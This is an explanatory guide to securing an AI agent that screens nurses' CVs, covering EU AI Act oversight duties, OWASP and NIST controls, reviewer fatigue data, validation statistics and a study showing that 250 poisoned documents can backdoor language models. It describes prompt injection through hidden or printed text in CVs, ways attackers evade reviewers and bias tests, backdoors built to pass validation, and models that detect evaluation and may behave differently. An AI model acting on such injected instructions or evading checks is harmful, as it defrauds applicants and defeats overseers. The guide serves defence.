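Paragraph 2 names accuracy and robustness but not cybersecurity, although "other relevant performance metrics" could include it. Paragraph 3 covers only accuracy, and the provider chooses the metric. The screening model's provider could satisfy it by declaring 94% accuracy, which doesn't measure how the model handles hidden text. Article 13 has further rules on the instructions, including one on circumstances that could affect cybersecurity.

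Paragraph 4 deals with things that go wrong without an attacker, such as a text extractor that skips a column. It requires technical and organisational measures and suggests backup or fail-safe plans. Its rule on feedback loops applies to systems that continue to learn after release. The screening model learns in batches, after each round of hiring, so a lawyer might dispute whether the rule covers it. This may not matter much, since Nolte and colleagues think a provider may have to deal with feedback loops under paragraph 1 anyway if the loops reduce accuracy.

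Paragraph 5 covers deliberate attacks. Where appropriate, providers must have technical measures against data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components used in training), evasion, attacks on confidentiality and "model flaws", a term Nolte and colleagues find vague. The list doesn't mention prompt injection, but Nolte and colleagues read it as a list of examples, and an applicant who hijacks the agent clearly alters its outputs by exploiting a vulnerability. A hiring manager who falsifies records fits the phrase "unauthorised third parties" less well, because he works for the employer.

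The wording is stricter for errors than for attacks. A system must be "as resilient as possible" against errors but only "resilient" against attackers. Nolte and colleagues suggest that this is because a provider has more control over its own faults than over attackers, and because nobody can anticipate every attack. Their explanation is reasonable, but the difference in wording could encourage a provider to spend more on preventing errors, which is the easier problem.

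The division is also unclear in places. The EU's Cybersecurity Act, an earlier law, defines cyber threats broadly enough to include accidents, yet a certificate under it can count as evidence that an AI system meets the cybersecurity part of Article 15. A provider should therefore check what its certificate covers before relying on it, particularly if the assessors spent most of their time on accidental failures.

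### When generalization robustness becomes a shared task

The data team is normally responsible for generalization robustness, but the security team should get involved when an outsider can reproduce the variation on purpose. Suppose the model that screens nurses' CVs often misses text in the right-hand column. At first this is an ordinary error that hurts honest nurses who list their certificates there. Once applicants notice it, a nurse with a suspended licence can disclose the suspension there, where a recruiter would see it but the model will probably miss it.

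The employer can sort the model's known weaknesses by whether applicants control what triggers them. Applicants don't control how a nursing college designs its certificates, so once the data team has ruled out tampering, it can handle a new design without the security team. For layout, file format, wording and hidden text, which applicants do control, the data team can measure how often the model fails on ordinary CVs, and the security team can look for the version of a CV that makes it fail most reliably.

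The two teams also share the work when a mistake could cause serious harm, because limits on what the agent may do protect against both errors and attacks. Some fixes to the model's input also help both teams. If the employer converts each CV to an image and lets the model read only the visible text, instructions hidden in white text no longer reach the model, and the converter may also recover the missing column. The conversion won't stop an applicant who prints an instruction to the agent in plain black type.

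## How do oversight and least privilege serve both safety and security?

If an applicant prints an instruction to the agent in plain black type, the agent may follow it. The employer can still use least privilege and oversight to limit what happens next, even if nobody knows why the agent went wrong.

OWASP's *General controls* lists the main causes of unwanted behaviour as poor training data, drift, engineering mistakes, feedback loops and attacks, and only the last of these needs an attacker. If the agent tries to email a job offer to 5,000 people for any of these reasons, the mail server can refuse the message, and a recruiter who sees it waiting for approval can reject it. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) similarly describes least privilege as limiting the impact of a component's "failure, corruption, or misuse".

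Least privilege prevents an action by denying the agent permission to take it. Oversight detects an unwanted action or holds it until somebody approves it. An employer needs both because permissions define, in OWASP's words, "what is permitted, not what is wise". They can stop the agent from emailing strangers, but they can't be used to judge whether a particular nurse deserved a rejection.

### Four levels of approval

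OWASP advises organisations to sort an agent's actions by risk before they deploy it, and to give each action one of four levels of approval. The employer might sort its agent's work like this:

| Level | What a person has to do | Actions in the screening system |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Nothing | Look up free interview slots, send the applicant a standard receipt |
| Soft confirmation | Read a notice, and cancel the action if it is wrong | Book an interview in a recruiter's calendar |
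| Hard confirmation | Approve the action after seeing its context | Email an invitation or a rejection |
| Human initiation | Start the task | Send a job offer, email the whole mailing list |

If nobody responds, a soft confirmation lets the action go ahead, while a hard one blocks it. Soft confirmation therefore suits actions that the employer can undo. A recruiter can delete a calendar entry but can't take back a rejection that a nurse has already read, and she may accept another job that afternoon.

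The size of an action matters as well as its type. An agent allowed to send one receipt without approval could send 5,000 one at a time, so OWASP recommends limiting the total for a session as well as each step. It also warns that approval requirements can weaken unnoticed when people are under pressure. For example, a recruiter with a long queue in the week before a closing date might lower rejections to soft confirmation and never move them back.

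### Permissions belong outside the prompt

Writing a limit into an agent's prompt, such as "email only the applicant whose file you are reading", is the easiest way to restrict the agent, but the model may not follow it. The model receives the limit and the applicant's cover letter as text in the same input, so instructions in the letter may lead the model to do something else. The model may also misapply the limit when nobody is attacking it. For both reasons, OWASP advises against putting authorisation in a model's instructions.

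The employer can enforce the rule in its mail service instead. The agent supplies an application number and a message, but no address. The service checks that the number belongs to the application the agent has open, looks up the applicant's address and sends the message there. A cover letter can still affect what the agent writes, but it can't make the service use a different address.

OWASP says an agent should act with the rights of the person it serves, so that it can't reach anything that person couldn't. Here the agent needs tighter limits too, because a recruiter can email the whole mailing list and search years of old messages, while an agent handling one application needs to do neither. If the employer had denied its agent access to old mail, the agent could not have found the nursing college administrator's password there.

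OWASP also suggests removing permissions automatically once an agent starts to process untrusted content. In the screening system every task begins with a stranger's CV, so the reduced permissions have to be the default. Another option is to split the work between two agents. The first reads the CV and can only fill in a form with fixed choices, such as "licensed: yes or no". The second writes the emails and sees the form but never the CV. An applicant could still get a false "yes" onto the form, but would find it hard to pass an instruction to the second agent.

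With narrow permissions, some legitimate tasks fail because the agent lacks a permission nobody foresaw it would need, and someone then has to adjust its access. OWASP observes that users generally have an incentive not to restrict their agents, since doing so takes time and may break something. NIST makes a similar point about security in general, warning that people may disable or avoid mechanisms that frustrate them.

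### Binding an approval to one action

Suppose a recruiter approves an email that invites a nurse to an interview on Tuesday at ten. If the system records only that he approved "an email", the agent could send a different one under the same approval. OWASP recommends a unique token for each high-risk request, which ties together the approver, the exact parameters and an expiry time. It could work as follows:

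1. The agent proposes the email and has to wait.
2. An approval service shows the recruiter the recipient, the full text, any links and the time of the interview.
3. When he approves, the service uses a secret key to compute a token from his identity, those details and a deadline, perhaps 30 minutes away.
4. The mail service checks the token against the message it is about to send. If a single character has changed or the deadline has passed, it refuses.

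The agent never has the key, so it can't make its own token. The token also has to cover everything that matters. If it covered only the recipient and the time, the agent could still swap a link in the text.

A token guarantees that the employer sends what the recruiter approved, which doesn't help if he approved something harmful. Whether he does depends more on what he sees in the second step. OWASP recommends that the screen show the agent's reasons, its relevant earlier actions, the likely impact and whether anyone can reverse it. It warns against passing on any urgency the agent has written into its request, such as a claim that the candidate will withdraw in ten minutes.

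OWASP recommends several approvers from different roles for critical actions, and a minimum delay as well for those with the highest risk. NIST lists consent from more than one party as a design principle, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to cause serious and irreversible damage. The employer could require both a recruiter and the department head to approve a job offer.

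### What a stop switch must guarantee

According to OWASP, operators need a switch that halts an agent immediately, whatever it is doing. The switch must always be available, outside the agent's control, and verified to work.

A button that sends the agent the message "stop" would not fit this description, because it would work only if the agent read the message and obeyed it. The switch should cut off the agent's access instead. In the screening system, it would cancel the agent's credentials, block its accounts at the mail and calendar services, and stop any other agents it had started. It would also have to hold outgoing mail, because if the agent had already queued 300 rejections for nine o'clock, stopping the agent would not keep them from being sent.

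The employer should test the switch on an ordinary day, because the test may reveal a queue or a scheduled job that nobody remembered. It also has to consider who could misuse the switch. If an automatic alarm stops the whole agent whenever a CV looks suspicious, anyone can halt recruitment on the closing day by uploading one. An alarm about one CV could suspend only that application, while any recruiter could still stop everything by hand.

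### Two thousand actions a month

Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions a month and 0.5% of them, or 10, are unwanted emails with a wrong or harmful message. Recruiters check every action and catch 80% of the unwanted ones, so 2 get through. Without limits on its permissions, the agent could send each of these emails to the whole mailing list of 5,000 people. With the limit in the mail service, each one reaches a single candidate.

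The most harm the agent could do in a month is then

> actions × share unwanted × share that reviewers miss × people each action can reach

| Measures in place | Unwanted actions that get through | People each can reach | Harmful emails, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Oversight only | 2 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Least privilege only | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 2 |

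In this example, the recruiters' reviews reduce the harm by a factor of 5, and the permissions reduce it by a factor of 5,000. The permissions also take less work, because the recruiters have to read 2,000 actions to catch 8 bad ones, or 250 for each one they catch.

If the unwanted action is a wrongful rejection, limiting the agent's access does not help the one nurse it harms. The agent needs permission to send rejections to do its job, and the harm to her is the same whether or not it can also access the mailing list. She therefore depends on the recruiter who checks the email.

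### Why the 80% fails against an attacker

The 80% is an average over the mistakes the agent happens to make. Suppose that in an ordinary month 8 of the 10 unwanted emails are obviously wrong, perhaps with another applicant's name at the top, and reviewers catch all of them. They miss the other 2, which look normal except for one changed letter in a web address. An attacker has no reason to send the obvious kind, so reviewers may catch far fewer than 80% of an attacker's emails.

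| Kind of unwanted email | Ordinary month | Reviewers catch | Attacker's month | Reviewers catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name at the top | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| One letter changed in a link | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 8 (80%) | 10 | 0 (0%) |

The reviewers are equally careful in both months. Real reviewers would probably catch a few of the altered links, but an attacker who tries several kinds of email can look for the kind they catch least often.

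An attacker can also choose when to act. OWASP advises watching for inputs that arrive at the times or through the routes with the weakest review, such as outside office hours or during a bulk operation. The attacker could also tire the reviewers himself by submitting sixty harmless applications before the malicious one.

The limit on recipients is much more reliable, because it is a maximum that applies whichever email the attacker chooses. If the mail service writes only to the applicant whose file is open, an applicant who hijacks the agent can email only himself. He might still get an interview he doesn't deserve, or an official-looking letter to show his bank. Someone who hides an instruction in a downloadable CV template could do more harm, since each applicant who used it would receive a fraudulent link. The employer therefore also needs to limit how many emails the agent can send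 in a day.

### How well do people review an agent's actions?

Human review can fail through approval fatigue or automation bias, which are easy to confuse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as people clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. For example, a recruiter might approve his hundredth invitation without reading it. Automation bias is a tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and it can affect even the first decision. A recruiter who sees the label "reject" might then read the CV for reasons to agree with it.

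Some of the best published figures on approvals come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default asked users before running a command or changing a file. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reported that users approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave a later figure of 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. In the hiring example, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of the agent's actions, because only 0.5% are unwanted. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. By contrast, it found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole piece of work. That suggests people look harder at a few large decisions than at many small ones, although developers may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

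Anthropic also ran an experiment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it did not run anything dangerous.) Anthropic then gave the same commands to its classifier, an automated check that blocks risky actions. The totals it published are enough to fill in the whole table:

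| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the classifier also blocked, but only 5% of the ones it missed. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 (89.6%), barely more than the classifier alone. An organisation that puts a person behind an automated check shouldn't assume that the person will catch what the check misses.

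The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. If the employer's agent takes 2,000 actions over 20 working days, a recruiter checking them all alone would review 100 a day and pass the fiftieth around midday.

These figures come from a developer and favour its own product. The testers were also not protecting their own work, so they had less to lose than a real user. A recruiter probably understands an email better than many testers understood a command. The 13.6% therefore doesn't transfer directly to hiring, but the 80% in the worked example looks optimistic by comparison.

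Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions in which the classifier decided. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

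Too many permission requests can also leave a system with no review. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off.

Anthropic let a classifier decide which actions to block. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced this as a preview in March, and in August the company made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and Claude can't make progress, the system goes back to asking the user.

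The safety company Apollo Research wrote two sets of attacks to find the classifier's blind spots. Across both sets, the classifier missed 12% of attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. An attacker could search for the remaining gaps in the same way. Despite its own experiment, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is reasonable if such changes are rare enough for people to read them properly.

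The employer can apply the same idea by reserving hard confirmation for the few emails that would do the most harm if wrong. It should also measure its reviewers instead of assuming 80%. It could copy the experiment by occasionally adding a fake bad email that can't be sent to the queue and counting how many recruiters approve it. OWASP recommends testing reviewers with false urgency and with long runs of routine requests, and limiting how many approvals one person can give in a session.

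Automation bias needs a different remedy, because even a rested recruiter may follow the label. OWASP warns that people who only confirm a system's decisions lose their understanding of the task and become slower to notice when the system goes wrong. For a sample of applications, the employer could hide the label until the recruiter has recorded his own view. This would keep him in practice, and the employer could use the disagreements to find where the model or the recruiter tends to go wrong.

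### What Article 14 requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, part of its online guide to the EU AI Act, the Act's oversight duty is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights during normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider either builds them into the system or identifies measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out.

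The provider must supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| What overseers must be able to do | Example in the screening system |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A recruiter knows that the model often misses text in the right-hand column, and can see that rejections of nurses have doubled |
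| Remain aware of automation bias | The recruiter knows that he may be agreeing with labels out of habit |
| Interpret the output correctly | He knows that a score of 70 doesn't mean a 70% chance of success in the job |
| Decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it | He invites a nurse whom the model labelled "reject" |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | He stops the agent without leaving candidates with half-made appointments |

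Article 14 requires that overseers be able to detect anomalies and unexpected performance, but it doesn't mention attackers. These problems could come from poisoned hiring records or from a new form of certificate, so a single monitoring screen could serve both this duty and the security team.

The Act sets an extra rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, but not for hiring systems. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

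Article 14's requirement on automation bias is weak because it covers only awareness, and a recruiter can be aware of the bias and still approve everything. The article sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes the division of responsibility between providers and deployers for reducing the bias as asymmetric. The provider has to make awareness possible, but it doesn't decide how many CVs a recruiter must check in an hour. An employer that trained its own model is both provider and deployer, so it can't blame a supplier if its recruiters have ten seconds for each applicant.

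### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Stopping the screening agent usually does little harm, because a candidate can wait a day for an email. But suppose the employer is a hospital that also uses the agent to fill tonight's empty shifts by texting nurses on an approved list. That evening, an alarm suggests that someone has hijacked the agent. If the hospital stops it, the attacker can do nothing more with it, but a ward may be short of nurses overnight. If the agent keeps running, it may send someone without a nursing licence to the ward.

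A system fails secure if a failure leaves it denying access, and fails safe if a failure leaves it in the state least likely to hurt people. The two often coincide, but not always. An electronic door that stays locked in a power cut keeps thieves out, but it also traps people if there is a fire.

NIST's catalogue covers both secure and safe failure. Under its principle of secure failure, components should fail in a way that denies access. SC-24, Fail in Known State, also covers failing to a state that prevents injury or damage to property. SI-17, Fail-Safe Procedures, leaves the choice to the organisation, which must list the failures it expects and the procedure for each one. The possible steps include alerting an operator, restoring settings, restarting, shutting down and doing nothing. A hospital could therefore comply with SI-17 by specifying a shutdown for every failure, even though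 this might harm its patients.

OWASP also leaves some room. If the service that checks an agent's permissions becomes unreachable, it recommends denying every action, but elsewhere it says that such an outage calls for an explicit choice between denying and allowing. The hospital should make that choice for each function before anything fails:

| Function | If the permission service fails | Why |
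|---|---|---|
| Sending job offers | Deny | A delay of a day does little harm |
| Emailing the mailing list | Deny | A wrong message reaches thousands of people |
| Reading tonight's rota | Allow, from a saved copy | Staff need it to fill shifts by hand |
| Texting nurses about tonight's shifts | Hand over to the night manager | Stopping may leave patients without care, and continuing may send the wrong person |

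Often the best response is to restrict the agent but keep part of it running. OWASP suggests removing some of a suspect agent's permissions so that responders can limit the damage without halting everything. The nearest control in NIST's catalogue is CP-12, Safe Mode, which restricts a system to selected functions when it detects certain conditions. NIST cites air traffic control and nuclear power plants as examples of where this matters. In safe mode, the hospital's agent might still list the nurses who are free tonight, while the night manager sends the texts.

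The hospital also needs another way to do the checks that the agent normally relies on. NIST's CP-13, Alternative Security Mechanisms, covers substitutes for failed security functions, including substitutes that may be less effective. If the service that confirms nursing licences is down, the night manager could check each licence against a list printed that morning. This is much better than no check, although the list might miss a licence suspended at noon.

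Article 14 calls for a system to halt in a safe state, while OWASP says the agent should stop immediately, whatever it is doing. The hospital can do both by using the switch to cut off the agent's access at once. A simple program that doesn't use a language model then shows the night manager which shifts the agent had filled, which nurses it had texted and who has not yet replied. SC-24 similarly calls for organisations to preserve information about a system's state when it fails, so that they can restart it with less disruption.

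All of this relies on a night manager who can still fill a rota by hand. If the agent has done the job every night for a year, the manager may never have phoned the nurses, and half the numbers may be out of date. The hospital could have its managers fill the rota without the agent one night a month, while nothing is wrong.

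## What can continuous validation detect, and what does it miss?

A recruiter who approves emails one at a time may not notice that the screening model has become slightly worse since its last update. Continuous validation can reveal this because the employer repeatedly tests the model on cases with known correct labels. It works well for changes that affect many applicants but much less well for small changes, and it will almost never find a well-made backdoor.

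### The procedure

| Step | What the employer does | Value when nobody is attacking | Value against an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose metrics | Measures accuracy, precision and recall, overall and by group | Shows whether the model is good enough for hiring | Reveals damage to one group that the average would hide |
| Protect the test set | Stores it apart from the training data and the model, under separate access rights | Keeps test cases out of training, where they would inflate the score | Stops someone who has poisoned the model from altering the test as well |
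| Set triggers | Tests after each retraining, before each release and every week in between | Catches bad updates and drift | Catches poisoning before release and tampering after it |
| Set an alarm threshold | Decides how far a score may fall before somebody investigates | Saves staff from chasing chance variation | Limits the damage an attacker can do unnoticed |
| Investigate | Compares the model, settings and data with the last approved versions | Finds faults | Finds tampering |
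| Respond | Restricts the model, stops it or goes back to an earlier version | Ends the harm | Removes the attacker's changes |

The timing of a test determines how much harm it can prevent. A test before release can keep a model trained on poisoned hiring records from ever being used on applicants. But if someone alters the model while it is in use, the employer won't find out until the next weekly test at the earliest.

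If validation raises an alarm, operators can switch the model off, but OWASP also suggests continuing to use it if the drop in performance is temporary and within acceptable limits, limiting it to lower-risk tasks, or having people check more of its output.

The nearest control in SP 800-53, CA-07 (Continuous Monitoring), requires an organisation to decide what to measure and how often, to keep assessing whether its controls work, and to respond to what it finds. The organisation chooses the metrics, so the employer could include its model's accuracy, but it could probably comply by monitoring only the usual things, such as access rights and missing software updates. NIST proposes CA-07 for its predictive AI overlay, but its January outline gives only the control's name, with no advice on testing models.

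*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists how often to test among its open questions. The report, which NIST published in March as AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. The workshops were in April and May 2025, so the report predates many current systems. It records what practitioners found difficult but doesn't measure how common each difficulty is.

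### Where the right labels come from

The employer needs the correct label for each test case, which is hard to get in hiring because the employer never sees how rejected applicants would have done the job. Rao and colleagues describe the lack of reliable labels to test against as one barrier. After a system goes into use, correct labels often arrive late, cost a lot or never become available.

Suppose a manager has marked every successful recruit from one college as a failure in the hiring records. If a random tenth of those records were then set aside as a test set, the false labels would be in both the training data and the test set. A model that learned to reject the college's graduates would agree with the test labels and score well. Protecting the test set from later changes would only preserve the false labels.

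A safer method is to have several experienced recruiters independently label a set of past applications without seeing the model's labels or the manager's records. The set should include the original CV files, because a test on already extracted text won't reveal a faulty text extractor.

A fixed set of this kind can reveal changes in the model, but not in the applications it receives. If a nursing college redesigns its certificate, the applications in the set still contain the old design, so the model's score on them stays the same. To detect drift, the employer also needs recruiters to label a sample of recent applications. This takes more of their time, and an attacker may have submitted some of those applications.

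### What 1,000 test cases can show

Suppose the model labels 95% of applications correctly, and the employer tests it on 1,000 random cases. On average it will get 950 right, but the score varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. If the employer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should set the threshold at 1.645 standard deviations below 95%:

> threshold = 0.95 − 1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) ≈ 0.939

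The alarm therefore goes off below about 93.9%. How often it catches a real fall depends on the size of the fall.

| True accuracy | Chance that one test sets off the alarm |
|---|---|
| 95% (no change) | 5% |
| 94.5% | 19% |
| 94% | 43% |
| 93% | 86% |
| 92% | 98% |

These figures use the normal approximation. They assume that the employer knows the 95% exactly and draws a new random sample for each test.

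The test is very likely to catch a fall of two points but will usually miss a fall of half a point. For an employer with 50,000 applicants a year, a half-point fall means 250 more people get the wrong label. To have an 80% chance of catching it in one test, the employer would need about 12,000 cases, which is a lot of work for a panel of recruiters.

Repeating the test every week with a new sample raises the chance of catching a half-point fall within ten weeks to about 88%. But a model that hasn't changed will also set off two or three false alarms a year, and staff may start to ignore them.

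The employer also has to choose a baseline to compare each score with. Suppose an attacker, or ordinary drift, lowers accuracy by half a percentage point at each of four updates, from 95% to 93%. If the employer resets the baseline to each new level and lowers the threshold with it, the chance that all four updates pass is about 46%. If it keeps the original baseline of 95%, the chance is about 2%. The employer should therefore lower the baseline only when it knows why accuracy has fallen.

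The fixed test set allows a more sensitive comparison, because the employer can see which labels have changed. Suppose the old model got 950 cases right and the updated one gets 942. Accuracy is now 94.2%, so there is no alarm. But if ten labels went from right to wrong and only two from wrong to right, the employer has reason to look closer. If changes in either direction were equally likely, at least ten of the twelve changes would be for the worse only about 2% of the time. The ten applications may also have something in common, such as a college.

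Participants in the NIST workshops wanted thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction, and Rao and colleagues list the lack of them among the gaps in current practice. The calculation above separates real changes from chance, but the people responsible for hiring have to decide how many wrongly rejected applicants are acceptable.

### How bias testing can reveal an attack

Attacks on a small group are easy to miss in an overall score. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 test cases are graduates of the college whose recruits the manager marked as failures, and the model's accuracy for them falls from 95% to 70% after the update. That adds about ten errors and lowers the overall accuracy to 94%, so the overall alarm has a 43% chance of going off.

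Suppose the employer also tests the group separately, using 40 cases. If accuracy for the group is 95%, the employer can expect two errors, and five or more would occur by chance about 5% of the time. If accuracy has fallen to 70%, it can expect twelve errors, and the chance of at least five is over 99%. Testing the group separately would therefore almost certainly catch an attack that the overall test would probably miss.

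However, an employer that tests twenty groups this way will get about one false alarm each time. If it raises the threshold to seven errors per group and each group has 40 cases, the chance of any false alarm falls to about 7%, and the test still catches the attack about 98% of the time.

Bias tests usually compare groups that the law protects, such as women or ethnic minorities, so they can miss an attack that affects another group, such as graduates of a particular college. An attacker who knows which groups the employer tests can target one that it doesn't. The security team should therefore add groups that somebody might want to harm or favour, such as applicants from a competitor.

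An alarm for one group doesn't show that anyone attacked the model, since honest but harsh performance reviews could have the same effect.

### Backdoors and the 3/q rule

The employer can't find a backdoor with test cases that lack its trigger. If a share q of cases contain the trigger, the chance that n random cases all lack it is (1 − q)ⁿ. The employer needs about 3/q cases for a 95% chance of including the trigger.

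| Share of cases with the trigger | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

Validation can also miss a trigger that appears in the data. A model with 95% accuracy makes about 1,500 ordinary mistakes in 30,000 cases. If one case in 10,000 contains the trigger, about three of the 30,000 will, and three more mistakes won't noticeably change the accuracy score.

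The attacker can also choose a trigger that honest applicants never use. If the trigger is the name of an invented certificate, no past application in the test set will contain it, so testing more past applications won't reveal the backdoor. OWASP warns that attackers often design backdoors to pass validation.

### How few poisoned documents a backdoor needs

An attacker may not need much poisoned data either. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

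The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They gave larger models proportionally more text, and they also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document contained an ordinary passage followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

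The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. When tested on 300 passages with and without the trigger, the models wrote normally if the trigger was absent.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model. They trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The poisoned model scored about as well on standard benchmarks as an unpoisoned one, so a customer who validated it with those benchmarks would not have detected the attack.

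The results have limits. Gibberish is easy to produce and measure, and more complex behaviour may require more poisoned data. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the original training survives the safety training that commercial models later receive, and they describe earlier findings as inconclusive. In another experiment, they found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models larger than 13 billion parameters.

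Anthropic also argues that getting any text into the training data is harder for an attacker than supplying enough documents, and that an attacker who could guarantee a place for one web page could make that page longer. This is reasonable for text from the public web, but less reassuring for the employer, whose managers already write the records that train the screening model. The figure of 250 may not apply to that model, since the study covered only language models. Even so, the employer shouldn't assume that a growing archive of accurate records will dilute the effect of a few hundred false ones.

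The employer can instead look for a backdoor in the training data, for example by searching for unusual phrases that appear almost only in successful applications. It can't do this for the agent, because the agent's language model comes from a supplier, so it has to rely on least privilege there.

### Faults that Claude's tests missed

Validation can also miss ordinary faults that affect thousands of people. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three faults made its Claude models worse in August and September of that year.

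| Fault | Began | Effect | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | Worse answers to 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and to as many as 16% in the worst hour | Began to deploy a fix on 4 September |
| Engineers misconfigured some servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Reversed the change on 2 September |
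| New code exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that prepares programs for the chips | Late August | The model sometimes dropped the likeliest next word from consideration | Reversed the change for one model on 4 September and another on 12 September |

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. Its evaluations hadn't shown the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The faults also produced different symptoms on different systems, and the compiler bug was erratic, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

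The 1,000-case test shows why the first fault was so hard to detect. Suppose a model with 95% accuracy had wrongly answered every misdirected request, or 0.8% of the total. Its overall accuracy would have fallen to about 94.2%, and the alarm would have gone off only about 31% of the time. Many of those answers were probably still acceptable, so the actual fall would have been smaller. If the employer ran its test on a separate machine, the misdirected requests would not affect the score.

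On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the first fault much worse. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Complaints rose sharply, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the change. It has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

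Even so, the company had similar trouble in spring 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes to its coding product made Claude seem worse, and the company's evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first. One change, an instruction to keep answers short, had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop, and withdrew the instruction. Running the original tests for longer would probably not have helped, because they didn't measure what the instruction had damaged.

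In both cases, users noticed the problem before the tests detected it. The employer can't rely on applicants to do the same, because a rejected applicant usually doesn't know how the model treated anyone else. Recruiters see many applications, so the employer could track how often they overrule the model, and for which kinds of applicant.

Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use. Testing the live system may help with this, because the employer could mix test applications in with the real ones, where the agent would be less likely to recognise them. The employer would have to keep the test applications out of the hiring statistics and the next round of training data.

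### Telling drift, faults and poisoning apart

An alarm tells the employer that the score has fallen, but not why. It can narrow down the cause with three checks.

| Cause | Do the model and settings match the approved version? | Score on the fixed test set | Does the previous model do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Yes | Unchanged | Not on recent applications |
| Faulty server or text extractor | The model does, but other software may not | Lower on the live system, normal on a clean machine | Not on the same faulty system |
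| Someone altered the model or its cut-off after release | No | Lower | Yes |
| Poisoned hiring records | Yes, because the employer approved the poisoned model | Lower, perhaps for only one group | Yes |

The employer should first compare the files and settings with the approved versions, since this takes minutes. OWASP's *Development-time threats* recommends doing this for prompts and other agent settings while the system is running. For the model file, the employer can compute a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and compare it with the one recorded at approval. A match rules out later tampering with the file but doesn't show that the approved model was sound.

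It also helps to know what changed shortly before the score fell. OWASP AI Exchange advises recording each model release and rollback, and any changes to prompts and safeguards. If rejections of nurses doubled on the day the employer installed a new text extractor, the extractor would be the first thing to check. But the records may be scattered. Rao and colleagues report that participants in the NIST workshops described difficulty with logging across distributed systems. The screening system has at least a web form, a model, an agent and a mail service, and a supplier may run some of them.

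Poisoning is the hardest cause to confirm, because an honest mistake in the records produces the same pattern. The employer can retrain the model without the suspect records and repeat the test. If the score recovers, those records probably caused the fall. Someone still has to check whether the records are false by comparing them with other evidence, for example by asking a second manager about the recruits.

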